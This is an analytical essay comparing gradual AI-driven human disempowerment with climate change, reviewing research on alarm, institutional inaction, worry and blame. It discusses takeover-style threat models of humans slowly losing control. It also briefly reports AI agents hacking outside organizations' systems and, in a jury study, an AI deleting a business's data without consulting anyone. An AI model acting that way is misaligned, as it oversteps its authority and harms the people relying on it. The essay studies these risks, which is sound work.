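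It should also be easier to find someone to blame. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, writes that seven large American technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research. But the companies that build AI are often not the ones that hand decisions over to it. In the food example, the distributors do that, and a developer could reply that it only sold them a tool, much as an oil company can say that it only sold petrol to the people who burn it.

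Fossil fuels and AI both benefit their users immediately, so immediate benefit alone can't make AI harder to resist. But the benefit of AI can be more closely tied to its harm. People who heat their homes want warmth, and they can get it from a source that emits less carbon dioxide. A company that lets AI make its decisions saves money partly because no human has to check them, so it loses some of the saving if it brings the human back. It may have no alternative that gives it the same benefit without the loss of control. Some uses of AI avoid this problem. For example, a doctor can get a second opinion from an AI system and still make the decision.

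Diffuse AI harm is harder to measure than climate change. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in parts per million, and governments can set emissions targets. Kulveit and colleagues write that many social systems have no external reference point for measuring how well they serve people. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation, which may indicate whether humans can still understand it. None of these is as clear a measure as a gas concentration. For example, a law might be long and confusing because of AI or because of lobbyists. Without a good measure, people may not learn of the loss in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly warns that, with military systems, people might detect small losses of control only after they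 have given up their authority.

But a measure wouldn't necessarily produce alarm. Scientists had been charting the rise in carbon dioxide for decades when Gilbert wrote that nobody seemed to care. For AI, a measure might do more to help regulators decide when to step in than to alarm the public.

### Who makes the comparison

Kasirzadeh explicitly compares AI risk to climate change. She writes that each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor, although together they can change the climate irreversibly, and that AI disruptions could add up in the same way. She argues in detail for this account of how the harm would build up, using research on how failures spread through power grids and financial markets. She also describes it as a "boiling frog" scenario, after the frog that supposedly stays in a pot because the water warms so slowly, but she offers much less support for the idea that people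 would fail to react in time. She likens AI risk to the build-up of nuclear weapons too, though in that case each side had an obvious enemy.

The campaign group PauseAI makes a claim similar to Gilbert's in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. It says that people evolved to fear heights, loud noises and large animals with sharp teeth, and that a superintelligent AI triggers none of these fears. PauseAI cites no study of how people react to AI, and its claim concerns a superintelligent machine rather than diffuse harm. Most of the other obstacles it lists, such as denial of death and the difficulty of imagining large numbers of victims, would apply equally to an openly hostile machine.

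*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives three psychological reasons why warnings of human extinction have failed to mobilize the public. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The paper supports each reason with earlier research, mostly on subjects other than AI. It does not list the lack of a perpetrator as a reason. In its test of campaign messages, those about risks to jobs and to children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. This fits the idea that people respond to what is close to them, but the messages differed in too many ways to show whether a perpetrator would have made a difference.

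In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, the company director Stéphane Chatonsky (2026) argues that climate change has thermometers, satellites, ice cores and decades of international institutions, while AI has nothing of comparable weight. He concludes that the world is taking climate change seriously and AI hardly at all, whereas Gilbert used climate change as his example of a neglected danger. Chatonsky documents the difference in institutions but only asserts that a lack of "legibility" helps to explain it. Forty years of work on climate change could explain much of the difference without any psychological cause. He also worries most about a single AI system that values something more than human wellbeing, so his comparison is little evidence about harm with no agent behind it. He invests in AI companies and advises them, which makes his alarm somewhat more notable but doesn't strengthen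 his explanation.

In the blog post *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren sees the same similarities but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Dahlgren argues that the public has already heard the alarm about both dangers but political will is lacking, and traces both dangers to big companies that put profit first. If Dahlgren is right, both dangers have perpetrators, and weak action needs another explanation.

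The comparison is therefore well supported on the structure of the harm, but much less so on people's feelings. Jedlička attacks it on this second point. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. treat the public as onlookers, although new technology has repeatedly provoked organized resistance. English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, though presumably nobody had built the machines to ruin them. For AI, he points to hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data and the Hollywood writers' strike. He adds in a footnote that when a company lays people off, the real cause matters less than whom or what the public holds responsible. A harm that starts without a perpetrator might therefore soon be blamed on one, because people who lose their jobs will look for someone or something to hold responsible.

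Jedlička's charge is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss protest and revolution but expect AI to make both less effective. His historical cases also show that people resist losing their livelihoods, which is different from resisting a slow loss of control that has not yet harmed them. The textile workers, for example, could see the looms that threatened their work. He admits that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and that society could drift towards disempowerment for a long time before a sudden revolt. If the revolt came after governments had automated their police and armies, it might well fail.

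## The institutional explanation of climate inaction

Jedlička doubts that the public will merely look on as AI spreads, and other researchers have raised a similar doubt about climate change. Gilbert, Markowitz and Shariff looked for the cause of climate inaction in human psychology. According to the institutional explanation, most people do care, but a mistaken belief that few others do, and resistance from companies that profit from fossil fuels and governments that protect those companies, stop them from acting. If so, climate change is poor evidence about how people react to a threat without a perpetrator, because lack of concern was not the main obstacle.

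### Why some cities act and others don't

In *We Are Not Not Evolved to Respond to Climate Change* (2014), Jennifer Jacquet, who then taught environmental studies at New York University, replied to Gilbert. She granted that evolution hadn't prepared people to deal with climate change, but it hadn't prepared them to read or scuba dive either, and they do both. She also pointed out that some places were responding much more than others. Bristol planned to cut its carbon emissions by 40% between 2005 and 2020, and Hamburg planned to take most cars off its roads by 2034. Miami, one of the cities most exposed to climate damage, kept building along its coast. People in all three cities have the same evolved brain, so the brain can't explain why they behaved differently. Jacquet thought beliefs, culture, power and economics could explain it.

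Her argument explains differences between cities better than it explains why the world as a whole does so little. The lack of a perpetrator can't explain those differences, since it is the same for every city, but it could still make all of them do less. Gilbert could reply that Bristol would have planned much deeper cuts if a dictator had been warming the planet. Bristol's and Hamburg's targets were also only plans. Still, Bristol had no more of a perpetrator to fight than Miami did, so a city can at least commit to large cuts without one.

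Jacquet cited research showing that ninety corporations, some of them state-owned, supplied the products behind nearly two-thirds of historic carbon dioxide and methane emissions. A small group like this can defeat a much larger one even if nobody is indifferent. Suppose a law would cost a coal company $100 million a year and save ten million people $20 each. The public would gain twice what the company lost. But few people will spend an evening writing to a senator over $20, while the company can spend several million dollars on lobbyists and still save far more if the law is defeated.

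Jacquet also noted that governments had banned the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, though she admitted that energy matters far more to the economy than those chemicals did.

### Four objections to the psychological explanation

Seven years later, Jacquet and the psychologist Quentin Atkinson criticized this whole line of research in *Challenging the Idea That Humans Are Not Designed to Solve Climate Change* (*Perspectives on Psychological Science*, 2021). They listed 25 "psychological barriers" to climate action that other writers had proposed and made four objections to explaining inaction by such barriers.

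Their first objection is that it ignores how much people differ. In a 2019 Pew survey, 59% of Americans called climate change a major threat to their country, compared with 38% of Israelis and 90% of Greeks. More Americans (62%) worried about the terrorist group ISIS, as Gilbert would predict, but climate change ranked as the top threat in most of the countries surveyed. His comparison with terrorism may therefore describe Americans better than it describes people in general. People also differ in what they do. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, an experiment in 63 countries, found that average belief in climate change differed little between countries, but the share of people willing to post about it on social media ranged from 18% in Latvia to 93% in Kenya.

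They also object that psychologists draw overly simple lessons from their research, because the same trait can help or hinder action. Markowitz and Shariff wrote that uncertainty gives people room for wishful thinking, but it can also make them cautious. The urge to conform may discourage someone from buying an electric car when all the neighbours drive pickups, and encourage it when they drive electric cars.

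A further objection is that research on psychological barriers puts responsibility on individuals. Psychologists have mostly studied households and paid far less attention to politicians and executives. Atkinson and Jacquet contrast Lee Raymond, who stepped up ExxonMobil's opposition to climate policy when he ran the company, with John Browne, who publicly accepted climate science as head of BP. The choices of two such men could matter more than those of millions of customers. Programmes to change household energy use have saved only 1% to 3% on average, according to a review that Atkinson and Jacquet cite.

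Finally, they worry that people who think inaction is natural will excuse it. They cite research in which people were less willing to punish discrimination when they thought that automatic mental processes had caused it. This is a reason to present the psychological explanation carefully, but it is not evidence that the explanation is false.

Only one of the 25 barriers concerns intent, and Atkinson and Jacquet trace it to two works, Gilbert's essay and Markowitz and Shariff's article. By contrast, they list eleven works that mention the difficulty of giving priority to distant events. They argue in detail against the claim about distance, but not against the one about intent. So even if they are right about the research as a whole, the lack of a perpetrator could still weaken alarm.

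Varella, Novaes and colleagues (2025), in *Not evolved to save the planet*, take a position in between. They accept that people have evolved tendencies that affect how they treat the environment, but argue that the same tendencies can lead people to destroy or protect it, depending on social and economic conditions. On this view, the lack of a perpetrator might matter much more in a country where oil companies fund election campaigns than in one where they don't.

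### Do people think climate change is far away?

Researchers have tested the claim about distance much more thoroughly. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviewed opinion polls, studies of whether people who see climate change as distant do less about it, and experiments designed to make it feel closer.

The 27 polls suggest that most people already think climate change is happening now and nearby. *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* (Reynolds, 2024) summarizes some of them, including one in which 76% of Americans, 82% of Europeans and 98% of Chinese respondents said that climate change was affecting their everyday lives. The answers depend on the wording, however, since only 21% of people in a British poll said that it had already affected them significantly. The belief isn't new. Grist, an environmental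 news site, notes that 48% of Americans told Gallup in 1997 that global warming had already begun. In a February poll by YouGov (2026), nearly half of Americans expected to see catastrophic effects in their lifetimes.

The studies of action gave mixed results. Some found that people who saw climate change as distant did less about it, and others found no connection. In some, people supported climate policy more if they thought the worst harm would fall on poor countries far away. More than 80% of the 30 experiments found no evidence that making climate change feel closer led people to do more, but small experiments can easily miss small effects.

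Later, larger experiments have given more support to the idea that distance matters. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* reports that, in the 63-country experiment, a message designed to make climate change feel closer raised belief in the threat more than any of the ten other messages.

Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, measured effort as well as belief. They gave 3,055 people from six countries a series of choices between resting for ten seconds, which earned a small donation to charity, and rapidly clicking boxes on a screen to earn a larger one. The money went either to a climate charity or to one that provides food. People made more effort for the climate charity after a message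 that made climate change feel closer, and also after one that presented climate action as patriotic and as a way to protect their way of life. These people had also taken part in the 63-country project, so the two results aren't fully independent. Clicking boxes is also easier than giving up a car, so the effect may not extend to larger sacrifices.

The finding that people see climate change as near could even help the argument about perpetrators. If most do, distance explains less of the 47-point gap between terrorism and global warming in the 2011 Pew survey. That leaves more to be explained by Gilbert's other three features, including intent, but also by causes he didn't list, such as party loyalty.

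### Willing to pay, but doubtful about everyone else

Our World in Data describes a survey by Andre et al. (2024) of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Worldwide, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and another 6% said they would give a smaller amount. Most people (89%) also agreed that their national government should do more.

Respondents also guessed how many out of 100 others in their country would give the 1%. The average guess was 43, below the real figure of 69, and people guessed too low on average in all 125 countries. This mistake could discourage action, because many people contribute only if they expect others to.

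In the survey, people who guessed that a larger share of others would pay were more likely to be willing to pay themselves, by 0.46 percentage points for each extra point in their guess. If higher guesses make people more willing to pay, correcting the 26-point error would raise the share willing to pay by about 12 points, to around 81%. But willingness may instead shape the guess, since people willing to pay may assume that others are like them.

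Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, tried correcting a similar mistake. Their 3,653 participants, in 11 countries, underestimated how many of their compatriots believed in human-caused climate change, by amounts ranging from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. The researchers then told half of them the real figure. Believers who learned it became very slightly more willing to voice their opinion to strangers, but no more willing to change how they lived or to have the government give climate change higher priority. In a follow-up study in Brazil, people raised their estimates by about 11 points after seeing the real figure, so participants in the main study had probably taken it in too.

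The misperception is real and persists. ecoAmerica's *American Climate Perspectives Survey 2026 Volume I Toplines* (2026) also reports that Americans underestimate how much others care. But so far there is little evidence that this causes much inaction. Correcting the misperception might have a larger effect if people learned that others would pay, not just that they believe in climate change, or if they heard it from friends over several years instead of once in an online survey.

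### Is stated concern cheap?

A defender of the psychological explanation can reply that Gilbert's claim was about alarm, and that people can tell a pollster the government should do more without being alarmed or giving anything up.

Recent American polls partly support this reply. In a Pew survey, 73% of adults wanted the United States to take part in international climate efforts, and 60% thought the federal government was doing too little (Kennedy and Pula, 2026, *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*). Fewer people reported strong worry. In a Gallup poll, 44% worried "a great deal" (Jones, 2026, *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*), and in a Yale survey cited by The Nation (2025), only 29% were "very worried".

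Most Americans also refuse to pay. In the 2025 poll behind the University of Chicago's *Americans’ Attitudes and Actions on Climate Change*, only 38% would accept a charge of $1 a month, down from 52% in 2021. *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate* (2026), from the same university's energy policy institute, EPIC, puts the average amount that Americans would pay in 2026 at about $29 a month, the lowest in a decade after adjusting for inflation. The average would be $29 even if 71% of people would pay nothing, as long as the rest would pay $100 each. For a household that earns $34,800 a year, $29 a month is 1% of income, and it is a smaller share for the many American households that earn far more.

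But people may refuse for reasons other than indifference. AP-NORC (2025) asked about a fee imposed by Congress that would raise the household's energy costs. Someone very worried about the climate could still distrust Congress or think somebody else should pay. In EPIC's 2026 poll, 62% wanted companies to pay a carbon tax. Answers to the question used in the 125-country survey also predicted donations when researchers tested it on a separate American sample. People who said they would give 1% of their income donated 43% more real money to a climate charity than those who said they wouldn't.

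#### Priorities

Issue priority is a harder test, because politicians can safely ignore a worry that doesn't affect how people vote. The defenders are right that climate change ranks low. It was not among the three leading issues in Saad's report on voters' priorities in October 2026, and *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (Insurance Journal, 2026) described it as "in the background" of that year's election campaign.

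Low priority can't fully explain the inaction, though. In the University of Chicago's 2025 poll, about half of Americans called climate policy very important, roughly the same share as for immigration. Yet the federal government made immigration enforcement one of its main aims, while it withdrew from the Paris climate agreement and weakened environmental rules. Fewer than a quarter of Americans, and fewer than a third of Republicans, supported the withdrawal and the rollbacks.

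The party breakdown explains the difference better than the averages do. Among Republicans, 65% considered immigration very important and only 28% said the same of climate policy, while among Democrats 69% said so of climate policy and 48% of immigration. Republicans held power, which suggests that an issue can matter to half the country and still make no progress if that half's party is out of power. This supports the institutional explanation, at least for one country in one year, although it doesn't show that fossil fuel companies were responsible.

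The two explanations can also work together. A government risks less by siding with an industry against the majority when few voters will change their vote over it. If people with no perpetrator to blame are angry enough to say so in a survey but not angry enough to switch parties, the industry needs less influence to get its way.

#### Decades late

The defenders can also argue that people became worried too late. Gallup has tracked worry about global warming since 1989, and it was highest in 2020 (46%), 2017 (45%) and 2026 (44%), according to Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026). Atkinson and Jacquet report that the share of people worldwide who called climate change a major threat in Pew's surveys rose from 56% in 2013 to 67% in the survey published in 2019. Had concern been this high in 1989, it might have prevented decades of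 emissions. Nearly half of Americans thought in 1997 that warming had begun, but they were not necessarily worried about it.

This reply is strong for the early decades and weaker for the recent ones. In 2026 Americans were about as worried as in 2017, but the federal government was undoing climate policy. If a lack of worry had been the only obstacle, policy should have become stronger once people were worried. Perhaps people needed to be much more worried than they have ever been, but then defenders of the reply should say how much worry would be enough. Otherwise they could explain any inaction by saying that people weren't alarmed enough.

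### What this predicts for AI

If weak alarm is the main obstacle, most people will feel calm about diffuse AI harm until it reaches them. If the institutional explanation is right, they will worry much earlier, whether or not they see a perpetrator, and governments will still do little. Companies that profit from AI will resist rules that cost them money, and voters will care more about prices than about AI harm. Governments that depend most on AI companies for jobs and tax revenue will probably be among the last to act. People will also underestimate how many others share their worry.

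In the food example, shoppers forced the government to drop its rule after prices rose. Under the institutional explanation, the twenty distributors might have stopped the rule before it reached any shop, by warning ministers about the price rise and offering to write a weaker rule themselves. The public might never have heard about it.

Wide concern followed by weak laws would fit this prediction, but it wouldn't rule out the psychological explanation, because the concern might be shallow. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many people would pay more or change their vote to get AI under control. Weak alarm would not explain the inaction well if many would and governments still did nothing, but if few would, the companies might hardly need to lobby.

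Data centres are an early but imperfect test of the institutional explanation. In EPIC's 2026 poll, 62% of Americans wanted to limit new construction and 73% wanted data centre owners to pay for electricity grid upgrades, with majorities of both parties in favour. Because the parties agree, a failure to act would be harder to blame on partisanship than inaction on climate change. But a data centre is a large building with an owner and an electricity bill, so people can oppose it much more easily than a gradual loss of human control.

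The resistance could also grow over time. If governments come to depend less on their citizens, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, public concern will influence AI policy most in the early years, when AI has done the least harm.

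## The view that AI already has a perpetrator

People may see a perpetrator behind AI harm, contrary to what the comparison with climate change assumes. Computers have been film villains for decades, and a few very rich companies build the most capable AI systems. If the public already has a perpetrator in mind, Gilbert's theory predicts plenty of alarm about AI, perhaps even about harms nobody intends.

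The perpetrator could be the machine itself, because AI does things that look deliberate. It could also be a person or company that people blame after something goes wrong, because they find it hard to accept that nobody was responsible.

### A machine that looks like an agent

The humanities scholars Agar and Vilaça argue in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (2025) that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans in every kind of thinking, is a "charismatic" threat. They borrow the word from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for the quality that makes followers treat a leader as having exceptional, almost supernatural powers. Conservationists similarly call some species charismatic. The public cares a great deal about Siberian tigers and hardly at all about the sandy blind mole-rat, though both are endangered. Agar and Vilaça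 compare superintelligence to the tiger and climate change to the mole-rat.

Their main example is Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and launches nuclear missiles. They note that few people warned about Skynet have to ask what it is. They accept that ChatGPT was new evidence of what AI could do, and so a good reason to worry a bit more about superintelligence. But they think some of the extra worry comes from films, which are not evidence. They don't estimate how much worry superintelligence deserves, so they can't show that people worry about it too much.

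A threat can be charismatic without having a perpetrator. Agar and Vilaça's other examples include cancer and the fungus that nearly wipes out humanity in the television series *The Last of Us*, neither of which intends anything. They also accept that the film *The Day After Tomorrow* made climate change more charismatic. It did so by turning slow warming into a sudden ice age, which in Gilbert's terms adds abruptness but not intent. Superintelligence may also owe some of its fame to speed and spectacle.

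The psychologist Iris Berent thinks the fear of a rebellious machine is much older than cinema. In the Los Angeles Times essay *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (2020), she explains that people expect a ball to move only when something pushes it, but aren't surprised when a person gets up from the couch, because a person has a mind. A robot vacuum cleaner fits neither expectation because it is an object that steers itself. Berent argues that people resolve the contradiction by attributing a mind to the machine, and then imagine that mind turning on them. Frankenstein's monster turned on people, and so did the golem, a clay figure brought to life by magic in Jewish legend.

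Berent thought a real machine takeover was nowhere in sight, partly because Siri still listed McDonald's when someone asked for restaurants that weren't McDonald's. That evidence is badly out of date. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) mention in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organizations' computer systems in 2026. With incidents like these, people can now picture a misbehaving machine without relying on films.

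*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether human-sounding descriptions of AI make people more likely to see a mind in it. In the study, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about AI. Some read, for example, that nobody understands how AI models "think", and others that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to how much responsibility people put on AI for harm, or to how much they feared that humans would lose control of it. Another 97 people read articles about AI catastrophes. Afterwards, they had a darker view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing, and they described a chatbot in more human terms than before. So frightening people about AI may make it seem more like a person. Participants read for only half an hour, however, so the study can't measure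 the effect of decades of films.

A famous villain doesn't guarantee a strong response either. In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Perhaps people know Skynet so well as entertainment that a warning about it sounds like fiction.

### The finite pool of worry

Agar and Vilaça fear that worry about Skynet will make people worry too little about climate change. They rely on Elke Weber's hypothesis of a finite pool of worry, which holds that more worry about one danger leaves less for others. On this view, AI competes with climate change for worry and has an advantage because it has a villain. Agar and Vilaça give no data on whether worry about AI has reduced worry about climate change.

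Weber and two colleagues had found some support for the hypothesis among Argentine farmers, who took part in a planning exercise and rated several worries from 0 to 10. When the exercise included a forecast of bad growing weather, the farmers worried more about the climate and less about politics, although the political situation was the same. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) also cites studies from Britain and the United States in which recession seemed to lower concern about climate change.

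The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger test, because it gave nearly everyone a new worry at about the same time. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) followed public attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people worried more about the virus, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry about it less. The researchers, who included Weber herself, concluded that attention may be finite but found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

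British data also support this. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh et al., 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020, the second time after three months of lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the respondent's own family, it fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Asked in June 2020 which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. Meanwhile, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. In the United States, *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State et al., 2022) found that people shared 80% fewer links about climate change on Facebook as the virus spread in spring 2020.

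The British survey measured whether people thought climate change was serious and real, so it could have missed people who still believed in the danger but worried about it less. Sisco and colleagues asked about worry directly, so their result is the better test. But Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite Norwegian research that found a small drop in climate concern during the pandemic, and a study of several European countries that found a rise.

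Błaszczyk and Dyczek analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Among those who said that the war had completely changed their lives, 56% were highly worried about suffering bad weather related to climate change within three years, compared with 44% of those whom it had affected least. After adjustment for age, sex and region, the odds of high rather than low worry were 2.35 times as great in the first group. The idea of a finite pool of worry predicts the opposite, and war might be expected to use up more of that pool than a pandemic. But the survey took place only once, so it can't show that the war caused the worry. Some people also tend to choose the top of any scale, and they would have reported both a completely changed life and high worry.

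The passage that Agar and Vilaça quote from Weber is actually about attention, which she calls "small and very finite". Their argument is more convincing as a claim about attention. Someone who spends an evening reading about superintelligence has less time to read about floods, but may worry about them just as much. The lost attention could still matter politically, since governments can more easily neglect a danger that nobody is talking about.

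Within AI, some critics feared that talk of extinction would distract people from harms already under way. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment with over 10,000 people found no such trade-off, according to Neuroscience News. In a comment quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He added that campaigners on AI's present harms and campaigners on catastrophe had often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

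### Finding a culprit

People may also imagine a perpetrator where none is evident. The psychologist Kurt Gray argues that people understand wrongdoing as an agent harming a victim. When they see only one of the two, they tend to infer the other, which Gray calls dyadic completion. Villagers who fall ill from arsenic in the rock might therefore start to suspect a neighbour of poisoning them.

Gray and Daniel Wegner applied the idea to religion in *Blaming God for Our Pain* (2010). They gave people versions of a story in which water suddenly rises in a valley where a family is having a picnic. The versions differed in whether the family drowned or only lost its lunch, and in whether the story mentioned a dam worker who caused the flood. People attributed the event to God most strongly when the family died and no human had caused it. So a serious harm without a human culprit can lead people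 to look for another kind of agent. But attributing a flood to God is different from being alarmed by it. Some believers are comforted by the thought that God caused a disaster, and insurers use "act of God" in their policies for losses that nobody could have prevented.

Other experiments suggest that people look for enemies when they feel that events are out of control. *An Existential Function of Enemyship* (Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild, 2010) reports four studies, two of which are described in detail in Pacific Standard's *The Comforting Notion of an All-Powerful Enemy*. In one, during the 2008 presidential campaign, University of Kansas students considered how much control they had over either serious matters, such as disease and their job prospects, or trivial ones, such as how much television they watched. Those who had thought about the serious matters believed more strongly that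 opponents of their candidate were rigging voting machines. In the other study, students read either that the government was coping well with the recession and crime or that it was failing at both. They then chose whether a friend, an enemy or chance was the most likely cause of various events in their own lives. Students who had read that the government was failing blamed an enemy for bad events more often.

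The participants were students at one American university, and later experiments on threatened control and belief in conspiracies have had mixed results. If the effect is real, diffuse AI harm could produce it too. In the food example, a regulator's failure to find out why milk costs more in one town than in the next is poor evidence that anybody is in charge.

Rothschild, Landau and colleagues, in *A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating* (2012), tested a similar idea on environmental damage. They define scapegoating as blaming a person or group far more than they deserve, and propose that people do it either to feel less guilty about their own part in the harm or to get a clear explanation for something that seems inexplicable. In the first of three studies, some participants read that people like themselves had caused the damage, and others that its causes were unknown. Both versions increased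 scapegoating, the first by making people feel guilty and the second by making them feel less in control. Diffuse AI harm could involve both motives, since many of the people it hurts will have used AI themselves and few will understand what caused it.

The environmental experiments are a problem for the view that AI has a perpetrator and climate change doesn't. If people readily find culprits for harm that no one obviously caused, they should find them for climate change too, and some do blame the oil companies. Then either climate change was never a good example of a threat without a perpetrator, or the culprits people find for themselves don't produce much alarm. The first possibility undermines Gilbert's explanation of climate inaction. The second means that dyadic completion may not make people more alarmed about AI either.

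In the last of Sullivan and colleagues' studies, thinking about an enemy whose power was unclear made people calmer if their sense of control was under threat. They saw less risk in the world and felt more in control of their own lives. It may be less frightening to think that one bad company is responsible for AI's harms than to think that nobody is in control of AI.

### Whom people blame for AI

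The best recent evidence on blame comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an unintended harm. Each participant judged two of four cases and divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. Of the 190 people who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case.

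About 40% of participants blamed the AI for leaking a manuscript and 37% for deleting a business's data, but only 16% blamed it when criminals used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, and 10% when the harm came from a weight-loss plan. One participant assigned the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had deleted files "without checking with anyone first". People who thought the AI systems they used had more of a mind were hardly more likely to blame the AI, which counts against the idea that blame depends on seeing AI as human.

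So most participants never blamed the machine, even though it was on the list. The researchers had first taught them legal tests for fault, such as whether someone had taken reasonable care, which may have made some of them reluctant to find software at fault.

The researchers then told participants that AI isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. One participant had first given 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the company had taken over the AI's share, it would have had 55%. Instead, the participant gave the company only 30%, the user 45% and the victim 25%. In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user or the victim. That figure may overstate the shift, because people might just have scaled up everyone's share to reach 100% again. After allowing for this, blame still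 moved towards the user or victim in 27% of the judgments that had blamed the AI.

Other experiments suggest that people still readily blame developers. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants saw developers as a cause of harm even when the AI played the main role. Adding a developer to the story made participants judge the human user less harshly but hardly changed how they judged the AI. They also judged a developer who ignored test results for profit much like one who had never run the tests. People apparently hold developers responsible even without malice or a decision to ignore a known danger.

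Surveys reveal less about blame. Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) reports that when Americans ranked who was responsible for harmful AI-generated political content, only 12% put the platform hosting it first. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which more people named higher electricity costs as their main concern about AI (29%) than job losses (21%). People worried about electricity costs could come to blame data centres, but the pollsters didn't ask whom they blamed.

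Party loyalty may also affect who counts as the culprit. The Washington Times (2026) reports an Axios Harris poll in which 44% of Republicans, compared with 35% of Democrats, said their opinion of AI had improved in the past year. If the gap grows, one party could blame AI companies that the other regards as national champions, and AI would look more like climate change than its critics expect.

### One culprit and a larger process

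Defenders of the climate comparison can accept most of this evidence and still expect a weak response to diffuse harm. Someone who fears Skynet watches for a machine that disobeys, but every system in the food example does what its owner wants. It buys cheaply, delivers on time and keeps the company in business. People watching for rebellion might therefore see nothing wrong until the deliveries stopped.

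Agar and Vilaça make the related complaint that *Terminator* tends to crowd out discussion of less dramatic consequences of AI, such as lost jobs and the environmental cost of training models. Berent similarly warns that fear of a robot uprising can hide preventable problems. The experiments on worry suggest that people can fear an uprising and still care about their jobs, but they don't show whether those people would notice a threat that is neither an uprising nor a layoff, such as humans slowly losing control of the economy.

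Dyadic completion also requires a victim. In the food example, shoppers haven't suffered anything during the years when managers give up most of their control, so they have no reason to look for a culprit. The laid-off buyers would be victims earlier, but their layoffs suggest a heartless employer as the culprit.

Blaming that employer wouldn't stop the process either, because its competitors would soon take its place, as in Critch's production web. Nguyen and colleagues' jurors had to divide 100% of the fault among at most four parties. Competition wasn't one of them, and a real jury couldn't assign fault to it either.

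People don't always need to understand a process to slow it down, though. If courts made every company pay for its AI's mistakes, each of the twenty distributors would have a reason to keep a person checking large decisions, even if no juror had heard of gradual disempowerment. None would lose customers by obeying the rule, since it would bind them all, at least until a foreign rival without the rule arrived. But courts can award damages only for a loss, so a shopper whose milk gets cheaper each year has nothing to sue for, even if humans no longer decide the price.

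## Experiments on intent and human cause

Courts are supposed to assess the cost of a loss separately from any punishment for the culprit. The psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske of Princeton University suspected that people can't keep the two apart, and that a loss seems bigger to them when somebody intended it. If so, Gilbert is right that intent makes a harm seem graver. But people cause climate change and diffuse AI harm without intending either. If a human cause is enough to make a harm seem grave, the lack of intent may reduce alarm only a little.

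### Harm magnification

In the first experiment in Ames and Fiske's *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), 80 people read about the chief executive of a profit-sharing company whose bad investment cost his employees part of their pay. Some read that he had made a mistake, and others that he had invested badly on purpose so that his employees would work harder for future profits. The employees lost the same amount either way. But people who thought he had done it on purpose rated the harm 39% higher on a scale from 0 to 100, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

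This is an example of harm magnification, in which people judge the same damage to be larger when they believe somebody intended it. The chief executive caused the loss in both versions, so a human cause can't explain the difference. The higher ratings were not necessarily a mistake, however. Employees whose boss has cheated them once have reason to fear he will do it again, and a rating from 0 to 100 could reflect that fear.

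Later studies left no such room, because participants had to add up a list of prices. They read about a town that had run short of water, then estimated the total of the costs that flashed past on a screen, such as $80 for lost medical supplies and $600 for lost crops. Thinking Slowly's *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), a blog post about the research, gives the figures for one study. The true total was $2,862. Participants guessed $2,753 on average if they had read that too little rain had fallen, and $5,120 if they had read that a man had deliberately diverted the river.

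The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* adds that the error persisted when the researchers paid people for accuracy and when they gave people a separate space for punitive damages. Participants who wanted to punish the man could have done so there and still added up the costs correctly.

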